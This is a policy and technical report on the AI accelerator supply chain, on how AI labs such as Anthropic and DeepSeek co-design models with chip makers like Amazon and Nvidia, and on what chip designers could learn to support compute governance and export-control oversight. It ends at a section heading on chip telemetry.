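# How AI Companies and Chip Designers Shape Each Other's Products, and What This Does to Governance Through Chips

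## Chips, their supply chain and the idea of governing AI through them

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), a type of chip first used for video games. Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) do the same work. Both spread the arithmetic over many small cores, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the gain over an ordinary processor at several orders of magnitude. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of accelerators or more, and only a handful of firms can make their essential parts. Compute governance builds on this dependence and concentration, using control over computing hardware, or visibility into it, to govern AI development.

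### From architecture to data centre

Google's TPU v7, or Ironwood, is produced by mostly the same companies as other advanced accelerators. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that counts the world's AI hardware, covers most of these companies.

Google is the TPU's chip designer. Its engineers decide the architecture, which covers how many arithmetic units the chip has, how much memory it has and how it connects to neighbouring chips. They need electronic design automation software for this because, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out, nobody can lay out billions of transistors without it. A design partner then turns the architecture into something a factory can make. Broadcom has long been that partner for the TPU. Epoch AI credits Amazon's Trainium chip to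 Annapurna Labs, Amazon's in-house chip team, with help from outside partners such as Marvell and Alchip.

At tape-out, the designer sends the finished design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other firms. For nearly all advanced accelerators, the foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan. TPU v7 uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, a name that now refers to a generation of manufacturing rather than the size of anything on the chip. Epoch AI estimates that the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, leave production about sixteen weeks before the finished chip ships. TSMC's most advanced production lines depend on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them.

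High-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the logic die, provides the constant supply of data the die needs. Its three makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins memory to logic in a step called advanced packaging. Its CoWoS process (chip on wafer on substrate) sets the pieces side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Even Broadcom's packaging platform for its custom-chip customers runs on TSMC processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026).

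The main bottleneck in making AI chips has shifted from packaging to memory. Epoch AI tracks four designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and finds that they took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output in late 2024 and early 2025. As TSMC added capacity, memory became scarce, and the shortage will probably last through 2027. Memory made up about two-thirds of the four companies' component costs by the end of 2025. Logic wafers were easier to get because the four used only about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge supply, with much of the rest going into phones and PCs, and could outbid other buyers. For regulators, this means that a restriction on high-bandwidth memory or CoWoS falls almost entirely on AI, while a restriction on leading-edge wafers would also affect phone makers.

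Finally, a systems integrator mounts the packaged chips in racks with networking, which then go to a data centre. Google runs TPUs in its own data centres for its own models and for tenants such as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's stock-market filing lists about $800 billion in TPU and GPU contracts.

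### Why hardware attracted regulators

Tim Hwang drew attention to computing power as a means of influencing AI in 2018. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), written by nineteen people from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, gave the idea its standard form. The paper begins with the three technical inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost, and nobody can withdraw it once it is public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that two people cannot both use at full capacity at the same time.

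Sastry and colleagues infer four properties of large-scale AI computing from this. It is detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the building that holds it is hard to hide. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can prevent others from using it, most crudely by unplugging it. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated in very few firms.

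AI computing is harder to detect than it may seem. Satellite images can show a data centre, but most large data centres hold general-purpose machines, and the outside of the building doesn't reveal whether they are training an AI model or running ordinary business software. Measurements do support the claim that the industry is concentrated, at least upstream. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scores each layer of the industry on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares every firm's percentage share of a market and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score.

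| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7 |
| Use of frontier AI models | about 1,150 | 9 |

US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. Cloud companies and AI developers fall below that line, while their suppliers' suppliers are far above it. The level of concentration has become least clear in chip design. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design at more than 90 per cent in early 2024, but that figure excludes Google's TPUs and all other non-GPU accelerators.

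Here, a chokepoint means a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that a rule on them reaches almost everyone downstream. Leverage means how much AI computing a rule at a given chokepoint reaches and how hard the rule is to avoid. Even a perfect chokepoint can give poor leverage if buyers anticipate the rule and stockpile, because a rule on new sales doesn't affect what they already have. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US export controls closed that market.

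### Three uses, and what governments have tried

Sastry and colleagues describe three ways a government could use control over computing power. *Visibility* means knowing who is developing and deploying powerful AI, and they suggest measures such as compulsory reporting of large training runs and an international registry of chips. *Allocation* means changing who has computing power, for instance by subsidising it for universities or defensive research, or changing the pace of the whole field. *Enforcement* means responding when someone breaks a rule. The proposals for enforcement are more speculative: physical limits on how many chips can work together, remote shutdown, or a lock that allows a large training run only when several parties agree. The co-authors disagreed widely about which of these measures were good ideas, and they warned about lost privacy, leaked trade secrets and concentrated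 power.

Governments have mostly used allocation, and mostly to restrict rivals. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the chips most useful for AI and much of the equipment for making them. It tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024. The controls can apply to a Taiwanese factory because the US foreign direct product rule extends American export law to certain goods that foreign companies make with American tools or software.

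Federal rules meant to give the government visibility into AI computing were shorter-lived. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and to disclose the location and power of very large clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Earlier that month, the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

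The formal repeal came only in November 2026, as part of a broader rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Foundries and packaging firms that take orders from unapproved designers must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip, and the rule gives them fewer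 ways to show otherwise.

### Who gets chips, who has them, what they do

Discussions of chip controls often run together three kinds of leverage that fail in different ways.

Governments use export licences to decide who gets chips. They make the decision before shipment, and it relies on the buyer being who the paperwork claims. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes how unreliable that paperwork can be. One smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to show inspectors, and then sent them to China.

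An up-to-date record of who has the chips might have exposed him, but CNAS found that neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials could reliably tell who held a chip after export. One remedy is a registry that gives every chip a number and records every transfer until the chip is destroyed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to the accounting of nuclear material. Another remedy is location verification, a technical check on which country or site a chip is in.

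Even a complete map of the world's chips would not show what they were used for, or who was using them. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips, also supplied computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Chinese firms can use chips this way without bringing them into China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives this gap as the reason for the November rule. But the rule relies on what exporters know about their customers and does not put any instrument on the chip.

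Knowing or limiting what chips do would require a meter or something close to it. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses proposals to adapt them into a meter. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish tools that only report, such as a trustworthy measure of workload size, from tools that also restrict, such as a licence the chip needs to keep working. Much of this depends on remote attestation, in which a device provides a signed statement of what hardware and software it is running, which can be checked from afar.

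A treaty on AI development would need both a record of where AI chips are and a way to measure what they are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments could rule out a secret, dangerous project if they could account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips were being used for something else. Sellers, resellers and owners can supply the information for the record, but measurements that an outsider can trust require the cooperation of whoever controls the chip's circuits and its lowest layers of software, which is usually the chip designer.

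### Who owns the chip

So it matters who the designer is and how it is related to the AI company. In the oldest arrangement, the AI company, or a cloud company acting for it, buys from a vendor, meaning a designer that sells its accelerators to others. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) describes an example. In this arrangement, a regulator can attach a condition to the seller, the sale or the invoice.

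Google opened a second route to AI chips when it announced its first TPU in May 2016. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) recounts how Alibaba and Amazon, and eventually Microsoft, began developing their own chips. When an AI company rents time on such chips, the cloud company never sells them, so a rule on chip sales doesn't apply. The cloud company still knows who its customer is and bills it for the hours used.

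In the third arrangement, the AI company designs the chip for its own use. OpenAI unveiled its first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026 and said it took nine months to go from design to production. The chip is built for inference (running a finished model to answer requests). Other firms still take part. Broadcom was the design partner, Telecompaper's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil AI inference chip for large-scale data centres* names Celestica as systems integrator, and TSMC is the manufacturer, according to the Taiwanese outlet TechNews' *OpenAI 首款 AI 推理晶片「Jalapeño」亮相，攜手博通設計、台積電生產* (2026).

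Real companies do not fit into a single category. The same TPU is Google's own chip when it runs Google's Gemini models and a rented one when it runs Claude. Financing can further blur the categories. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) reports on a loan from a design partner to the end user, which Anthropic's own filing describes as a source of potential conflicts of interest.

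In all of these arrangements, AI companies tell chip designers what their models need, and the resulting chips shape the next models. Does this exchange give chip designers knowledge that could support outside oversight or remote attestation? How much do the chips that AI companies design for themselves weaken rules that work through chip sellers?

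## How AI companies and chip designers shape each other's products

Co-design means developing chips and the models that run on them together, so that they fit each other. Chip designers work so far ahead that they need AI companies' help. Nafea Bshara, a co-founder of Annapurna Labs, puts the lead time for a new AI chip at 18 to 36 months (Goldman, 2025, *Inside Amazon’s stealthy chip lab powering its $8 billion AI bet*). Designers therefore have to decide how much arithmetic, memory and networking capacity a chip will have before anyone has trained the models it will run. The nine months OpenAI took for its Jalapeño chip suggest that the lead time can be shorter, but a lab can still change its models a good deal in that time.

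### What a designer needs to know

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a dense model, computing each token uses every parameter (a number the model learned in training). Suppose a dense model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, runs on a chip that reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second and does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

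To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes of parameters:

70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s ≈ 21 milliseconds

The arithmetic is two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, which makes 140 billion operations:

140 billion ÷ 1,979 trillion per second ≈ 0.07 milliseconds

So the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Doubling their number would barely speed up the reply, while doubling the memory bandwidth would halve the wait.

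Operators get round this by batching, or answering many users' requests at once. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for every request in the batch. Reading still takes 21 milliseconds, but each extra request adds 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic, so arithmetic becomes the limit only when the batch exceeds about 295 requests.

This result doesn't depend on the model's size, because a bigger model needs more reading and more arithmetic in the same proportion. To find the balance point, a designer needs to know the number format and how many requests the company expects to batch, which depends on the company's traffic and how long its users will wait.

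The calculation so far leaves out the time spent reading data stored for each conversation. For every earlier token, the chip keeps some intermediate results, called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. Each user has a separate cache, so a larger batch means more cache to read. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, puts the cache at about 328 kilobytes per token for Qwen-2.5 72B, a dense model close in size to the example. In the 0.07 milliseconds that one request's arithmetic takes, the chip can read about 237 megabytes, or the cache for some 720 tokens, which is about a page of text. If the average conversation is longer than that, reading memory takes longer than the arithmetic however large the batch is. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 70 kilobytes per token, which would raise the threshold in this example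 to roughly 3,400 tokens.

When a chip trains a model or reads a user's prompt, it handles many tokens at once and is usually limited by arithmetic, whereas writing replies is limited by memory. A designer therefore wants to know how a company divides its computing between these jobs. According to Downing, Anthropic's stock-market filing puts the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with most going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. This split is too coarse for chip design because research includes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, and producing those attempts is limited by memory, just as writing replies is.

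Many current models also divide some of their parameters into "experts" and use only a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. This saves arithmetic, but the experts are spread over many chips, so each token's data has to move between chips. Zhao and colleagues calculate that on a network carrying 50 gigabytes per second, these transfers alone limit DeepSeek-V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each user. On the 900-gigabyte-per-second links inside Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, the theoretical limit is about 1,200.

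To get a well-balanced chip, an AI company has to tell the designer its number formats, batch sizes, target speeds, the length of its conversations and the cache they need, its mix of jobs, and how its models spread work across chips. It also has to share the total parameter count, which determines how much memory the system needs. The designer doesn't need the parameter values or the training data, because they have little effect on how long the calculations take.

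### From profiling to a finished chip

Neither Amazon nor Anthropic publishes a calendar for their joint work, so the timings below are estimates based on Bshara's lead time. Each is given as time before the release of the first model to use the new chip.

| Step | AI company to designer | Designer to AI company | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling current models | Measurements it chooses to share | Tools that record what the chip is doing | Two years or more before |
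| Writing low-level code | Improvements to the chip's software | Instruction set and compiler | Two years or more before on the old chip, final months on the new one |
| Reporting bottlenecks | Faults and missing features | Software fixes now, hardware fixes in a later chip | Throughout |
| Simulating the future chip | Sizes of planned models, expected traffic | Predicted speeds | One to three years before |
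| Sharing a pre-release model | The model, or a stand-in of the same shape | Tuned software | Weeks or months before |
| Fixing the design | Final requirements, purchase commitments | Number formats, memory and networking | A year or more before |

Anthropic's work with Annapurna Labs on Trainium is the best-documented case. It began in 2022, when Anthropic asked to try the first-generation chip. Annapurna staff usually ask new customers what they plan to build, but Anthropic's engineers told them just to hand over the chip. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, told Goldman that he got access on a Friday, tried a few small neural networks and found that some basic functions didn't work. Annapurna had a full test report after the weekend. Semafor reports that an Anthropic employee had found a flaw in the compiler, the software that turns a model's code into instructions for the chip.

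By December 2025 the work was much more detailed. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* is a machine-made transcript of a talk at Amazon's cloud conference by Jonathan Gray, who leads Anthropic's work on running Claude on Trainium. Gray described a kernel, a small program that directs the chip's units through one part of a model's calculation. This kernel handled attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Amazon's profiler, which logs every operation to the nanosecond, showed that the matrix-multiplication unit was sometimes idle. The chip was moving results between two memory banks in many small operations. Anthropic's engineers rewrote the kernel to use fewer, larger ones, which made attention 13 per cent faster. After this and other changes, the kernel kept the matrix unit about 60 per cent busy on Trainium2 and more than 90 per cent busy on Trainium3.

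This kind of work depends on the designer disclosing how the chip works. Brown told Semafor that Nvidia tries to hide its instruction set, the basic commands its chips obey, and that Anthropic had hired engineers who could reverse-engineer it. Amazon agreed to open the instruction set of its Trainium chip. In return, Amazon gets code as well as complaints from Anthropic, which announced in November 2024 that it was contributing to Neuron, Amazon's software for Trainium.

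Simulation and the sharing of pre-release models are much harder to document. A simulator does the memory-and-arithmetic calculation above for every operation in a model, on a chip that doesn't exist yet. Amazon said in April 2026 that feedback from Claude's training workloads shapes future Trainium designs, but it mentioned neither simulation nor unreleased models. Gray joked about presenting Anthropic's model architectures, then declined, calling them trade secrets. He was speaking to a public audience, so his refusal doesn't show what Annapurna's engineers see in private. They may not need to see much, because a dummy model with the right dimensions and random parameters would run at nearly the same speed as the real one. A finished model also arrives too late to change the chip it will launch on, so it can help only with software and later chips.

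Once the designer has fixed the circuits, only the software can change. In the same talk, Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, explained how a choice about number formats led to another design choice. Eight-bit numbers are quick to process but cover a narrow range, so engineers rescale a model's values to fit. If one value is a hundred times larger than the rest, rescaling shrinks the others to nearly zero. Microscaling rescales small groups of values separately, so an outlier affects only its own group. Amazon built circuits for microscaling into Trainium3. These made matrix multiplication so fast that softmax, a part of attention that needs more precise numbers, would have become a bottleneck, so Amazon added an instruction that runs softmax four times faster. It also put switches between the chips to speed up the traffic between experts.

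Sources differ on how much Anthropic shaped Trainium's design. Diamant credited the underlying goal, a chip that sustains close to its peak speed, to Amazon's own software team. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025) write in *Amazon's AI Resurgence* that Anthropic is heavily involved in all Trainium design decisions and in effect uses Annapurna as its custom-chip partner. They argue that Trainium2 suits Anthropic because the company's heavy use of reinforcement learning makes memory bandwidth its greatest need, and Trainium2 is competitive on the cost of that bandwidth. On 16-bit numbers, Nvidia's GB200 does 2,500 trillion operations per second against Trainium2's 667, but its lead in memory bandwidth is smaller, at 8,000 gigabytes per second against 2,900. By the earlier calculation, arithmetic becomes the limit at a batch of about 310 on the GB200 and 230 on Trainium2, so Trainium2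 has more bandwidth relative to its arithmetic.

A good fit can also come from choosing well among finished chips, and the dates suggest that this happened with Trainium2. Amazon unveiled it in 2023. Just 18 months earlier, in mid-2022 at the latest, Anthropic had at most begun testing the first-generation chip. Anthropic had a better chance to influence the racks and networks around Trainium2, as well as Trainium3, which went on general release in December 2025. Its influence on later chips could be greater still. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips. It also committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud technology, including Trainium4 and an option on later generations. With an order of that size, Amazon can afford to add circuits that few other customers want.

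### Nvidia and DeepSeek

Much less is public about Anthropic's work with Nvidia. On 18 November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced what it called a "deep technology partnership", the first between the two companies. In a single sentence on engineering, which Nvidia also published, the companies commit to optimising Anthropic's models for performance, efficiency and total cost, and future Nvidia architectures for Anthropic's workloads. Neither company explained what data they would share or whether Nvidia would open its instruction set. The commercial terms are far more specific. Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which would take up to one gigawatt of computing capacity on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems.

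TechRepublic's *Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic Forge ‘Dream Come True’ AI Alliance* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected "an order of magnitude speed up" for Claude on those systems. Chips designed around Claude are unlikely to be the cause, because if Nvidia's lead time resembles Amazon's, a request Anthropic made in November 2025 would reach a finished chip between mid-2027 and late 2028. Any earlier gain would have to come from better software or from replacing older hardware.

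DeepSeek, which also had technical help from Nvidia, made its requests publicly. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs, and Zhao and colleagues describe how those chips limited the company and what hardware they would like instead.

| Problem | Request |
|---|---|
| When adding up 8-bit products, the chip keeps only 13 fraction bits, which can make training large models unstable | 32-bit precision for the running total, or a setting that users can adjust |
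| Rescaling small groups of numbers means moving partial results between two kinds of core | Rescaling inside the matrix unit |
| Up to 20 of the GPU's processor blocks handle communication instead of the model's arithmetic | A separate communication processor, and one framework for links within and between servers |
| Some errors escape the standard memory checks and can corrupt a long training run unnoticed | Stronger checks in hardware, and diagnostic tools for customers |
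| Models outgrow memory bandwidth | Memory stacked directly on top of the logic die |

These requests are specific enough for an engineer to act on, and any chip designer, including Nvidia's competitors in China, can read them and learn a lot about how DeepSeek trains its models. It is harder to tell whether the requests changed any chip designs. Zhao and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips already support microscaling, which meets the second request, so Nvidia had the idea before the paper came out.

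### How the chip steers the model

Chip design also shapes models, and DeepSeek gives the clearest evidence. To comply with US export rules, Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with the bandwidth between GPUs in the same server cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek's engineers responded by training without tensor parallelism, a method that splits each matrix across several GPUs and needs fast links between them.

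The engineers also changed how the model chooses its experts to suit the chip, which had been altered because of an American export rule. Even after the cut in their speed, the links inside a server were about four times as fast as the network between servers. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts and sends each token to eight of them. In the arrangement that Zhao and colleagues describe, the experts sit in eight groups of 32, with one group on each server. A token whose eight experts were on eight servers would have to cross the slow network eight times, so the engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The token crosses the network once for each server, and the fast internal links carry it to the right GPUs.

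An AI company may also have to abandon an idea that works because its chips don't support it. DeepSeek's engineers invented a number format, LogFMT, that in their tests preserved accuracy better than standard 8-bit formats when chips exchanged data. They dropped it because their GPUs had no circuits for it, and converting numbers in and out could add 50 to 100 per cent overhead to communication. A chip designer who knew about the experiment could add those circuits to a later chip, but people outside a lab wouldn't normally hear about a format it had abandoned.

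Amazon now makes models as well as chips. Its open-weight model Ergo, released in December 2026, uses an unusually simple formula inside its experts. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, find that the formula mainly improves speed, because it needs fewer calculations and parameters. They report that no other leading open model uses it. Amazon seems to have chosen the formula with hardware in mind, although a simpler formula would help on most chips, not only Amazon's Trainium chips.

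This influence is weaker when a company uses several kinds of chip. Claude runs on Trainium, Google's TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the software Anthropic built to share work among them, which reduces its dependence on any one supplier. A design that ran well on Trainium and badly on the other three would be expensive for Anthropic, so it has reason to avoid designs that suit only one chip. But Brown told Semafor that designing for more than one chip carries a huge upfront cost, and that no other lab was doing it at the time. Semafor also expected models trained on Trainium to run most efficiently there, which would draw Anthropic's customers towards Amazon's cloud. *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company has been building such a team, so it may soon fit its models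 to its own chips too.

### How much of this is promotion

Most public accounts of co-design come from companies with something to sell. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and in April 2026 it announced another $5 billion, with up to $20 billion more to follow. Amazon said in the announcement that the two companies' engineering teams talked almost daily, about matters ranging from small software improvements to "high-level architectural decisions" for future chips. Brown had used nearly the same sentence in an email to Goldman a year earlier. The two statements therefore count as a single piece of evidence with agreed wording.

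Reports from press visits need similar care. *An exclusive tour of Amazon's Trainium lab* (2026), in the copy on poweredbyai.app, discloses that Amazon invited the reporter and paid most of the costs of the March 2026 tour. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues are independent of both companies, but they sell market forecasts and don't say how they know what Anthropic decides. Earlier enthusiasm for Trainium also exceeded its use. In early 2024, its adoption among the largest customers of Amazon's cloud division was 0.5 per cent of the rate for Nvidia's GPUs, according to internal Amazon documents obtained by Business Insider and cited by Semafor.

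The technical details are more convincing because engineers could check much of Gray's kernel against Amazon's published tools and test DeepSeek's complaint about 13 fraction bits on the chip itself. These details show that AI companies know the chips thoroughly and can tell designers precisely what is wrong with them. None of these accounts traces a particular circuit in a finished chip to a particular lab's request, so AI companies' influence on the silicon itself is plausible but largely undocumented.

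Better evidence that suppliers learn about their customers comes from Anthropic's disclosures to investors. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its computing and also compete with it, may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs and use this in their own strategies. A company has little reason to mention this when promoting a partnership, but it can be sued for leaving out a serious risk when selling shares to the public.

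## What chip designers can learn about a lab's computing

Anthropic's warning to investors was about suppliers that compete with it, but a regulator or treaty inspector might want the same information. They would want to know how many chips a lab has, where the chips are, whether a large training run is under way, how much computing the run uses and what the model is for. Chip designers learn some of this from their sales records, from what labs tell them while a chip is being designed, from helping customers with their software, and from telemetry, the operating data that installed chips send back.

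| Designer's knowledge | How many chips? | Where? | Large training run under way? | How large? | For what purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Chips sold, but not who holds them after a resale | First delivery address | No | An upper limit | What the buyer declares |
| Design-stage disclosures | Planned orders | Seldom | No, only plans | Planned model size, but not the amount of training data | Rough split between training and serving users |
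| Engineering support | Chips in the jobs that engineers help with | Sometimes | Yes, while the help lasts | A good estimate, if the lab shares running time and speed | What the customer says |
| Telemetry | Chips whose operators enrol them | Site under which the operator enrols them | Probably, with a suitable classifier | A rough estimate | No |

### Orders and design briefs

A chip designer can use its sales records to estimate the most training a lab could do. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s each have a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, the cluster would need about 19 months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's revoked executive order. Anthropic's million or more Trainium2 chips, at 667 trillion operations per second each, could in principle reach the threshold in under two days. An overseer with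 the sales records could therefore rule out a very large run at a small lab, but at a large lab could learn only that such a run was possible.

Design-stage disclosures look further ahead, because a lab may describe a planned model to a chip designer a year or more before training it. But a model's size doesn't settle how much computing its training will take. The usual estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

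Two of the six operations are also needed for inference, and the other four work backwards to calculate how each parameter should change. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count, meaning those that each token uses.

A lab's brief to a chip designer includes the model's number of parameters, but the designer does not need the number of training tokens, because the chip takes as long to process the millionth token as the first. Two labs could therefore give a designer identical briefs, and one could then train its model for ten times as long as the other.

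### Nvidia and DeepSeek

Engineers who help with a training run can learn how long it took. In January 2026, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), wrote to the US Commerce Secretary about documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia. He wrote that Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", and complained that this had let DeepSeek get near-frontier results from chips that US policy meant to be inadequate for the purpose. Nvidia's stated aim was to improve its own products and encourage wider use of AI.

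An internal Nvidia report put the full training of DeepSeek-V3 at 2.788 million GPU-hours on the H800, a GPU-hour being one GPU working for one hour. Spread over 2,048 GPUs, that is about 57 days. It is also about 1.004 × 10<sup>10</sup> GPU-seconds, and multiplying this by the chip's peak speed gives the most computing the run can have used. Anyone who knows more about the run can get closer to the true figure:

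| What the overseer knows | Calculation | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours only | 1.004 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds × 1,979 trillion (8-bit peak) | At most 2.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| GPU-hours, and that all the arithmetic was 16-bit | 1.004 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds × 989 trillion (16-bit peak) | At most 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| GPU-hours and measured speed | 1.004 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds × 385 to 432 trillion | 3.9 to 4.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
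| Training tokens and operations per token | 14.8 trillion × 250 billion | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Training tokens and active parameters | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

The measured speeds and the 250 billion operations per token come from Zhao and colleagues. Their two speeds differ because they counted the work in attention in two ways. The last estimate is the lowest partly because it leaves out attention.

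All these figures are well below 10<sup>26</sup>, which is also the threshold in California's SB 53. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If DeepSeek had used only 16-bit numbers, the GPU-hours would put V3 just under that threshold. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and the 8-bit limit is twice the threshold, so the GPU-hours aren't enough to show whether V3 crossed it. The measured speed puts the total at less than half the threshold. Engineers who had helped tune the run would be well placed to know both the number format and the speed.

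They could also check whether the lab's figures were consistent. Zhao and colleagues report that the cluster processed about 273 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take about 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, which is 96 per cent of the total in Nvidia's records. A lab that wanted to understate a run would have to change several numbers consistently if its chip designer already knew one of them.

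Moolenaar's letter is good evidence that Nvidia gave DeepSeek close technical help, but much weaker evidence that Nvidia had private knowledge of the run. Nvidia may have learned nothing about the run's size that the public didn't know, because DeepSeek published the 2.788 million figure itself, in the same words that Moolenaar quoted from Nvidia's internal report. The documents cover Nvidia's activities in 2024, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, but Moolenaar didn't say when or how Nvidia obtained the number.

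Chip designers can learn least about what a model will be used for. Moolenaar wrote that Chinese military institutions had since begun to use DeepSeek's models. By his own account, however, DeepSeek was on no US blacklist when Nvidia helped it, nothing in the public record marked it as a military contractor, and Nvidia treated it as an ordinary commercial customer. He concluded that if Nvidia couldn't rule out military use, other exporters' assurances about their Chinese customers were worth little. Nvidia replied that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military, and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. This reply addresses whether the help mattered to China's armed forces, but not what Nvidia knew about DeepSeek's training. Even complete knowledge of the training would not have shown Nvidia who would later use the model, because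 a training run takes the same number of GPU-hours whoever uses the result.

A lab can also stop sharing. AI developers usually give Nvidia and AMD an early copy of a major model so their engineers can make it run well. In February 2026, Reuters reported in a story carried by The Standard that DeepSeek had not done this with V4, its next flagship model. Two people familiar with the matter said DeepSeek had instead given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a head start of several weeks. Reuters could not establish why.

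In the same story, a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a site in mainland China, apparently in breach of export controls. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of this and credit Huawei's chips. If that is right, Nvidia's sales records are unlikely to show where the chips really are. Nvidia had also lost its early access to the model. Early access is mainly useful for tuning how a finished model runs, so Nvidia might not have learned from it which chips were used for training. But the episode shows that labs take part in engineering support voluntarily, and that a lab under suspicion can withdraw without giving a reason.

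Labs may also need less help from chip vendors' engineers in the future. Ben Bajarin, chief executive of the research firm Creative Strategies, told Reuters that AI coding tools were cutting the time it takes to make software run well on a chip "from months to weeks". If a lab can do that work with its own AI agents, fewer of the vendor's engineers will see its code.

### What installed chips report to Nvidia

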